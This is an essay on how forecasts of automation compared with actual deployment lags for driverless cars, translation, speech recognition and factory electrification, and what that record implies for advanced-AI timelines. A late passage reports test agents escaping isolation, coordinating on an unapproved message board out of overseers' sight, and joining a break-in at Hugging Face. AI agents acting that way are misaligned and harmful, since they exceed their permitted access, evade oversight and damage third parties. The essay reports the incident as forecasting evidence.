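Brooks's lower bounds were more informative than their form suggests. As point forecasts, they have signed errors of −1, +1 and −8 years, and the first two are as accurate as any robotaxi forecast from the industry. It probably helped that he named precise events, such as service in ten cities, while others forecast "self-driving cars".

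Templeton's date for robotaxis in London is the best deployment date in the five domains, and it amounts to a capability date plus a lag. The World Economic Forum reasons similarly in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). It notes that early forecasts put mass adoption in the 2020s, and now expects driver assistance to dominate new private cars through 2035 and beyond, with large robotaxi services in only some cities. It also projects that driverless trucks will make up to 30% of new truck sales in the United States by 2035. It says a breakthrough, such as cars that need no detailed maps, could bring its dates forward. None of these forecasts is due yet.

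### The obstacle that mattered

According to Agrawal and colleagues, people in the 1990s and earlier saw the technology itself as a key barrier to driverless cars. Many in the car industry later called regulation the largest barrier, but the long waits for driverless cars in Arizona and Texas suggested that rare events on the road were a larger one.

Cautious forecasters named six obstacles to self-driving cars, including rare events. They deserve less credit for naming the right obstacle than it seems, because a list of six will probably include the one that matters. ALPAC deserves more credit because it singled out the cost of correcting machine translations, which remained a large part of the price of a reliable translation for decades. Nobody in the 1997 survey seems to have foreseen that the web would take customers away from voice booking.

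Moravec, who extrapolated from computing power, gave the most accurate diagnosis of the robot business. In *Rise of the Robots*, he described the small firms that had sold self-guided machines to factories in the 1980s and 1990s. "Technically successful, the robots fizzled commercially," he wrote, because they were expensive, unreliable and needed experts to install them. He still expected household robots by 2010 because he thought more computing power would solve these problems, but he allowed no time for solving them.

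### Failures on both sides

Capability forecasters repeatedly mistook a demonstration for a nearly finished product. Dostert's demonstration used 65 prepared sentences. In October 1995 Navlab V, a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle, drove itself more than 95% of the time on a trip from Washington to San Diego, using a laptop that Moravec rated at 25 MIPS, but the first paid driverless taxi was still 25 years away. The people who stage a demonstration choose the route, the day or the sentences, and a person handles whatever the machine does not.

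Forecasters also treated obstacles as permanent when they belonged to only one design. Highways needed special lanes only if the road did the sensing, a translator needed a handwritten encyclopedia only if it could not learn from text, and sensors had to be cheap only if families were to buy the cars. Each obstacle disappeared when engineers or companies changed the design. Rare events were a different kind of obstacle, because any car on a public street will meet them, whoever owns it and whatever sensors it carries.

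Getting around an obstacle usually created new requirements. Waymo does not need roads fitted with special equipment, but it does need detailed maps, depots and people on call, and the power cut in San Francisco showed that there can be too few people on call.

### Why some lags were short

According to Agrawal and colleagues, driverless-car forecasts were often based on how digital cameras, smartphones and personal computers had spread. Those products needed no permit, and a faulty camera does little harm beyond spoiling a photograph. The next table compares machines by conditions such as the need for a permit and the harm a fault can do. The lag in the table is the time from a convincing demonstration to the first routine service.

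| Machine | Lag | Cost of one error | Outside approval | Equipment at each site | Can a person take over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's neural translator | 0 years (2016) | Usually small | None | None | Yes, if the reader asks someone |
| METEO, for weather bulletins | 1 year (1976–77) | Mostly small | None | None | Yes, translators redo rejected sentences |
| Automatic landing in fog | 3 years (1964–67) | Many deaths | Aircraft, runway and crew | Radio beams and backup power | Pilots can abandon the landing |
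| Driverless taxis | 5 years (2015–20) | One or more deaths | Permits in some states | Maps and depots | Staff advise from a distance |
| Amazon's drones | 6 years (2016–22) | Usually damage to property | Federal | Launch sites | Hardly |
| Automated highway | 29 years so far (from 1997) | Many deaths | Federal, state and local | Every mile of lane | Not with half a second between cars |

No single column puts the machines in order of waiting time. Automatic landing in fog had the most serious possible error and needed three approvals, yet airlines waited only three years for it. Shladover's article in Scientific American suggests a reason. An autopilot rarely has more than one or two other aircraft nearby and has tens of seconds to decide, while an automated car must track dozens of vehicles and obstacles and decide in fractions of a second. He also noted that checking and testing software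 accounts for half the cost of a new aircraft, and that a car's software would have to be far more complex.

The variety of situations a machine has to handle and the harm its mistakes can do explain these cases better together than any single condition does. Google's translator has to handle every kind of sentence, but its mistakes do little harm. A mistake by an aircraft landing itself in fog could be fatal, but the aircraft always does the same thing at a prepared runway. Driverless taxis have to handle endless variety and can kill, and they took longer than either. The automated highway needs a separate explanation, because its lanes would have kept out most of the variety, but nobody would pay for them. With six machines and five or six possible causes, however, almost any theory will fit, so comparisons within a single technology are better evidence.

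The same translation software runs without checks on a tourist's phone but needs a human reviewer for critical medical text in the United States. In this case, the consequences of an error affected how people deployed the software rather than when it became available.

**Regulatory approval.** Getting approval delayed Waymo in San Diego by only months. Amazon's drones were slow to enter service even in Britain, which allowed test flights. The FAA was slow to allow drone flights beyond the operator's sight, but this limited expansion more than first use.

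**Equipment at each site.** Driverless trains have carried passengers around large airports for years, on tracks that nothing else uses. The airport owns the track, buys the trains and benefits from both. On the automated highway, states would have paid for the lanes, and drivers would have paid for the cars. The need for equipment at each site delays a machine's deployment much less when whoever pays for the equipment also benefits from it.

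Automation has been deployed sooner where a person can take over. Tesla's monitors in Austin and METEO's translators let both services start early, but employing them uses up part of the saving. Similarly, regulators accepted two-pilot airliners, in which one pilot can take over from the other, within a few years, while single-pilot airliners still have no date.

**Whether the work can change.** Amazon could rebuild its warehouses around robots, but Foxconn's phone models changed too often for that.

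### Electric motors in factories

The best-known account of slow redesign comes from the economic historian Paul David. In 1990 he compared computers, which were spreading through offices without visible productivity gains, with electric motors, which had spread through factories in the same way. He returned to the comparison in *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*.

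In a factory of the 1880s, one large steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts, usually overhead, and belts carried the motion to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the change to electricity between 1880 and 1930. Owners at first used motors to turn the old shafts, which saved some energy but left the building as it was. An intermediate arrangement, group drive, gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor.

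Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Material moved through it faster, and one department could stop for repairs without stopping the others. Devine considers the resulting gain in output per worker and per unit of capital more important than the energy savings.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, show how late the gains from electric power came. For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause was probably something they all shared. Over the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to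 nearly 80%.

David is often cited for the idea that organisations are slow to change, but he and Wright also give other reasons for the delay in electrifying factories. Old factories still worked, and replacing them was not profitable. Electricity from power companies became much cheaper only after 1914–17. The end of mass immigration pushed real industrial wages 50–70% above their level a decade earlier, which encouraged firms to use less labour. Investment was also high in the 1920s, so firms were building new plants anyway. Some of the delay therefore occurred because switching earlier would not have been worth the cost.

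*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compares industries that used a lot of power with industries that used little from 1890 to 1940, both in large urban counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant and in counties further away. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so factories near a plant got cheap electricity before others did.

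By 1900, output per worker in industries that used a lot of power was already growing faster near the power plants. By 1920, their lead in output per worker had grown by about 10% more there than elsewhere. These factories also added equipment and reorganised their workforce within ten years. When the researchers ignored location and compared only industries, they found the familiar long lag. They attribute the lag to the early benefits of electricity barely exceeding its cost for most factories.

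The factory-level census records no longer exist, as *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) points out, so both accounts rest mainly on totals for industries or places. Fiszbein and colleagues also measure output per worker, which rises when a firm buys more equipment, while David and Wright's figure adjusts for that. Still, the newer study makes slow reorganisation look less like an inevitable result of any new technology, because factories reorganised quickly where electricity was profitable.

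Automation has followed the same pattern. Machine translation was first used for weather bulletins, delivery drones for taking blood to Rwandan hospitals, and driverless taxis on the wide, dry streets around Phoenix. A forecaster who had asked where each machine would first be worth using could have expected a short delay there and a long one before it spread across the country. The pattern also explains how the car industry's forecast dates could be nearly right for the first paid driverless service but years too early for service in ten cities.

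### Rival explanations

#### Interested forecasters

People selling a machine have reasons to give early dates. Shladover wrote in Scientific American that marketers word their material so that readers can overestimate what a car does, and that journalists prefer the most exciting forecast. All three company dates in the table were too early.

But people with little to sell made the same mistake, including Quiggin, who had no car to market. The 1997 speech survey is better evidence because its respondents were mostly anonymous and answered every question on the same day. They predicted that machines would match human transcribers three years later than they did. Their date for voice recognition in the home was about 15 years too early by the community's own later estimate, since Moore and Marxer report a median of 2007 in the first survey and 2022 in the last. Bias would have pushed both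 answers in the same direction. Commercial interest probably explains why companies' dates were so early, but not why forecasts of use were less accurate than forecasts of skill.

#### Overstated capability

Speech recognition gives some support to the view that delays blamed on integration happened because the machines were less capable than they looked. Hannun points out that by 2021 machines had beaten professional transcribers on the two most studied tests, while people still understood speech better in most settings. The tests used short recordings without context. In one experiment he cites, a system got only 2.4% of names right without the user's contact list and 73.5% with it.

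For cars, the length of the lag depends on which demonstration you find convincing. The first paid service came 25 years after Navlab V in 1995, five years after the blind passenger's ride in 2015, and three years after Waymo's first tests in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat. Moravec described how factory robots came to run for years without a fault. Engineers fixed the most frequent failures, which revealed rarer ones, and then fixed those. Even so, the robots were that reliable only on prearranged routes. Much of the delay to driverless cars was work of this kind, which is better described as finishing the skill than as integration.

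If unfinished skill caused the delays, use should have grown after the skill improved. Driverless taxi service did spread once the cars could handle more situations. But travellers kept booking on the web even though speech recognition improved enormously after 2011, and pilots still land by hand in clear weather even though automatic landing has worked for sixty years. Unfinished skill therefore explains most of the delay for cars and probably for household robots, but little of it for speech and aircraft.

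#### Famous cases

A list drawn from famous disappointments will contain too many overestimates and leave out machines that people adopted before anyone had forecast them. The scenarios for solar power, for example, were too low.

The five domains show that a working machine can wait decades for routine use, as the automated highway did, and that companies can bypass an obstacle that experts thought essential. Five domains are too few to estimate how often either happens, or to give an average lag that a forecaster could apply to a new machine. They also overlap. The same advance in neural networks improved speech recognition, translation and cars' ability to recognise their surroundings, all within about ten years, so the late arrival of the skill in those three cases is closer to one surprise than to three.

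## What the record implies for forecasts of advanced AI

Forecasters of advanced AI disagree in much the same way as forecasters of driverless cars did. Some extrapolate trends in computing or test scores and expect machines to do most desk work within a few years. Others think institutions will take decades to adopt AI, however capable it becomes.

### Forecasts from computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, took up Moravec's question in a more careful form. She asked when a developer could afford to train a system that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and worked in four steps:

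1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. She used six guides from biology, ranging from what a human brain computes while growing up (about 10^24 operations) to what all nervous systems computed over the course of evolution (about 10^41).
2. Assume that better algorithms halve this amount every two to three years.
3. Project how much a rich developer will spend, and how much computing a dollar will buy.
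4. Find the year in which the affordable amount overtakes the required amount.

Cotra assigned a probability to each of the six biological anchors and combined them into a probability of transformative AI for each year, with a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative.

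The third step corrected an error that had put Moravec's forecast off by decades, because he had first assumed a government-sized budget. The first step remained weak. From 10^24 to 10^41 is about 56 doublings, so if affordable computation doubled every year, the lowest and highest guides would give dates 56 years apart. Yudkowsky objected, in the same dialogue as his imaginary Moravec, that the amount of computation evolution used is little evidence of how much engineers will need. Cotra had treated the evolutionary figure only as a soft upper limit, but her date still depended on weights she chose by judgement.

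Later models start from measured progress instead of comparisons with the brain. They center on effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. An algorithm that halves the computation needed therefore counts the same as twice as many chips. Forecasters use these models to estimate how fast effective compute is growing and whether AI that does research will make it grow faster.

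### Forecasts from task length

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon. Testers estimate how long human experts need for each of a set of software tasks, have the model try them, and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Forecasters extrapolate the trend in time horizons across successive models. METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days overall and every 131 days since 2023.

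*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take another 3.8 doublings, or 16 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one. The starting point is as uncertain as the rate. METR had few tasks long enough to test the model, and its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the faster rate, reaching a working month would take 21 months from the bottom of that interval and 6 months from the top.

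Forecasts of test results in 2026 have mostly been too cautious. In January Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by December, but by early March she thought this much too low. Panellists in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) forecast the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. People could solve all of it, while the best models scored under 1% in March. In November a model scored 70% on the standard setup. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures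 of progress. Speech researchers in 2009 and superforecasters in 2022 also expected skills to arrive later than they did.

Tests that software can mark automatically may still overstate what the models can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

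Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as the tasks AI handled at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's faster rate. A constant lag of about two years would be short by historical standards, but Naam finds that the gap is growing, so forecasters cannot simply add a fixed number of years to the extrapolated date.

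### When AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, adds a feedback loop to these trends. It argues that AI will take over coding and speed up research, which will produce AI that can do the rest of a researcher's job. That AI will then improve its successors, and soon afterwards AI will be able to do any desk job. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented this as a detailed scenario in *AI 2027*. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level AI, though their median dates were later.

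The group has since stopped relying mainly on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. They prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and had to reach 20, and that uplift minus one doubled every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. A doubling time of ten months would give early 2030.

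Critics doubted that the 2025 scenario was on course, so its forecasters scored it themselves. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on their numerical measures at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at 75%. One critic replied that most of that score came from benchmarks and data-centre construction, and that the research speed-up, on which the whole scenario depends, was only 17% of the predicted amount. Defenders pointed to AI companies' revenue, which later exceeded the scenario's forecast.

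METR published a report on Anthropic in November after its staff spent eleven weeks at the company. It estimated that an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) take this to mean that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. The most aggressive version of their own model, less than three months old, had given that under a 4% chance. They now expect an AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

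Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must have sped up far more than model progress has. Better software is only one source of that progress, so doubling the overall pace through software alone requires finding improvements two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computers for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must grow by a factor of 4 to 9. After allowing for improvements getting harder to find, she estimates a factor of about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of 12.

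Other estimates are lower, though they measure different things. Kwa (2026) inferred a more than twofold uplift from a report that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people working with a newer model needed 4.4 hours to match what others did in 8 hours with an older one. That 1.8-fold gain is over an older model, so the gain over working without AI should be larger.

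The evidence for a doubling has serious gaps. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Across all developers, the index sped up only 1.4-fold. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress and said that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research is closer than he thought, but points out that a shortage of computers for experiments could still slow progress later.

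One year of faster progress is also little data to extrapolate from. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula for cost trends, the typical error of a two-year forecast is about two thirds larger with one year of data than with 25. Unlike Kurzweil, the AI Futures Project has a measured acceleration to work from, but it is very recent.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known argument from deployment obstacles is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction, and advice about how to treat the technology. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

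Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that run at different speeds. In an example from the law journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Benchmarks measure progress in invention but are weak evidence of whether a product is useful. Diffusion requires people and organisations to change how they work, which limits its speed however fast invention goes. In safety-critical work, Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to trail capability by decades.

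Critics answered that hundreds of millions of people took up chatbots within a few years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is instant but fitting AI into real work takes time. There is good evidence for this distinction. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in August 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users had been using its more powerful reasoning models on a given day, although those models had been available for months. Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with some of their supporters. Interest in their original essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, but they think it strange that a single product should change anyone's view of where AI is heading.

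Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view and the superintelligence view can each look like a tautology to the people who hold it. A forecast of "decades" is hard to score unless someone names an event and a date, as Brooks did for driverless taxis. Narayanan and Kapoor's historical case is also weaker than it looks, because factories reorganised quickly where electricity was highly profitable, and AI may be highly profitable in some kinds of work.

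### Where the record carries over

Regulated work will probably follow the pattern of translation and aviation, where regulators still want a human reviewer or a second pilot. An AI that reads scans or approves loans may perform as well as a professional and still need an organisation to accept liability for its mistakes. Physical work also depends on machines that someone must build, buy and repair, and Moravec's household robots show how long that can take after the computing is cheap enough.

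Human backup will also matter. A person who steers nine in ten code changes does for an AI agent roughly what remote assistance staff do for a driverless taxi. An overload like the one during the San Francisco power cut could be worse for AI, because thousands of hospitals or banks could rely on the same model and run into the same flaw at once. An organisation that has dismissed the people who used to do the work can't bring them back that quickly.

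### Where it does not

Software needs no factory or depot to reach its users. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. At the eightfold rate, revenue doubles every four months, while the world's stock of factory robots took almost seven years to double. But revenue can come from a few heavy users, such as software firms. In August 2025, just under 10% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The share is surely higher now, but it shows that AI revenue can grow rapidly before most firms have changed how they work.

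Unlike an airline with a new landing system, an AI company can also put a new model to work on its own research the day it finishes training, without asking anyone. Outside checks come later, if at all. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Companies' freedom to use their own models weakens the historical analogy more than any other difference between AI and earlier machines. The developer pays for the integration, keeps the benefit and sets the rules, and these conditions produced the shortest lags in the record.

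AI may do some of the integration work itself. Much of the time between buying software and using it well goes to connecting it to old databases, writing tests and retraining staff, and coding agents can already do the first two. Unlike Foxconn's robots, a capable agent might adapt to each new form or procedure. So far, the evidence that agents can do this work is strongest for well-specified jobs. Agents also can't accept liability or persuade a hospital board, and faster programming shortens the delay very little where those are the slowest steps.

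Finally, a system can cause harm before anyone deploys it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI discovered the board only after the break-in, as Mowshowitz describes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The deployment lag protects the public from a bad driverless car because the car stays on a test track until someone lets it out. It gives much less protection against software that can reach the internet from inside a test, so for this kind of harm the capability date matters more than the deployment date.

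### Four dates instead of one

A single date for "advanced AI" hides most of these differences, so forecasters could instead give four dates, each tied to an event that an outsider can check.

| Date | Possible event | Lag after capability | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability in tests | A model completes 80% of expert tasks a month long, including some that only people can mark | None | Time horizons and harder benchmarks |
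| Use inside AI companies | At a leading developer, fewer than 10% of code changes need a person's help | Probably months | Company records that outsiders have inspected |
| Use in lightly regulated work | AI does most of the work of one desk occupation, such as bookkeeping, at half the firms that employ it | Probably years | Surveys of firms, payrolls |
| Use in certified or physical work | AI acts without a professional's approval at most providers in a large country | Years to decades | Licences, liability rules, insurers' terms |

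Capability extrapolation suits the first date, where past forecasts had small errors and several predicted dates that were too late. It also suits the second date better than it suited driverless cars, though code that companies write for themselves is an easy case, and research judgement may lag behind coding. For the other two dates, forecasters need to study the obstacles in each occupation, as Templeton seems to have done for taxis in London.

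Much of the disagreement between the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor is about different rows of this table. For example, AI could replace researchers at one company in 2027 while most hospitals still require a doctor's signature in 2040. They still disagree about the later lags. The Project expects automated research to produce systems so capable that these lags shrink, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to keep setting the pace of adoption.

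### A worked example

Suppose a planner wants to know when AI will do most of the work in licensed desk professions, such as reading scans or auditing accounts, without a professional approving each result. The forecast combines a probability distribution over when AI becomes capable of the work with another over how long deployment takes after that.

A cautious forecast of capability comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked when most of its panel would agree that an AI on the market outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Among those who expect this before 2100, the median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These figures roughly match four equally likely dates: 2033, 2044, 2057 and 2075.

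The fast version of the capability forecast assumes four equally likely dates of 2027, 2027, 2029 and 2035. The two 2027 dates reflect the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, which gives a 50% chance before 2028. The last two dates are guesses. The Project's milestone is harder than the panel's because the AI must beat top experts.

For heavily regulated work, I assume that the lag between capability and deployment is equally likely to be 3, 6, 14 or 30 years. Automatic landing in fog took three years, driverless taxis took eleven to reach ten cities, and flight engineers took about thirty to disappear from cockpits. For lightly regulated work, I assume equally likely lags of 0, 1, 3 and 9 years.

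**Independence.** Assume that the lag does not depend on the capability date.

Each version gives sixteen equally likely combinations, which in the cautious version range from 2036 (2033 + 3) to 2105 (2075 + 30). The table shows the median result and how it changes when a single input is varied.

| Case | Cautious capability dates | Fast capability dates |
|---|---|---|
| Certified work | 2063 | 2041 |
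| Certified work, every lag halved | 2059 | 2035 |
| Certified work, wait for capability halved | 2051 | 2039 |
| Lightly regulated work | 2055 | 2031 |

The choice of capability forecast changes the projected date most, by 22 years for certified work and 24 for lightly regulated work. In the cautious version, halving the wait for capability saves twelve years and halving every lag saves four. In the fast version, halving every lag saves six years and halving the wait saves only two or three, because the wait is already short. A planner who believes the AI Futures Project should therefore put more effort into studying liability and licensing than into refining the capability date, and one who believes the panel should do the opposite.

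Both capability inputs have known weaknesses. The panel's dates are probably too late, because it answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, and its time-horizon forecast was nearly out of date within weeks. The Project's dates rest on one year of acceleration at one company, much of it measured with evidence outsiders cannot see. The panel's median expert gave a 20% chance that the milestone will not come before 2100. On the cautious dates, the chance of routine use in certified work by 2063 is therefore about 40% rather than 50%.

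The least safe assumption is that the lag doesn't depend on when AI arrives. If AI arrives early, regulators will have had less time to prepare, and the lag may be longer. Pairing the earliest capability date with the longest lag, the next earliest with the next longest, and so on gives 2058, 2063, 2063 and 2078. The median stays at 2063, but the latest date falls from 2105 to 2078. If very capable AI does most of the integration work, the lags shrink regardless of when it arrives, and the row with halved lags is the better guide.
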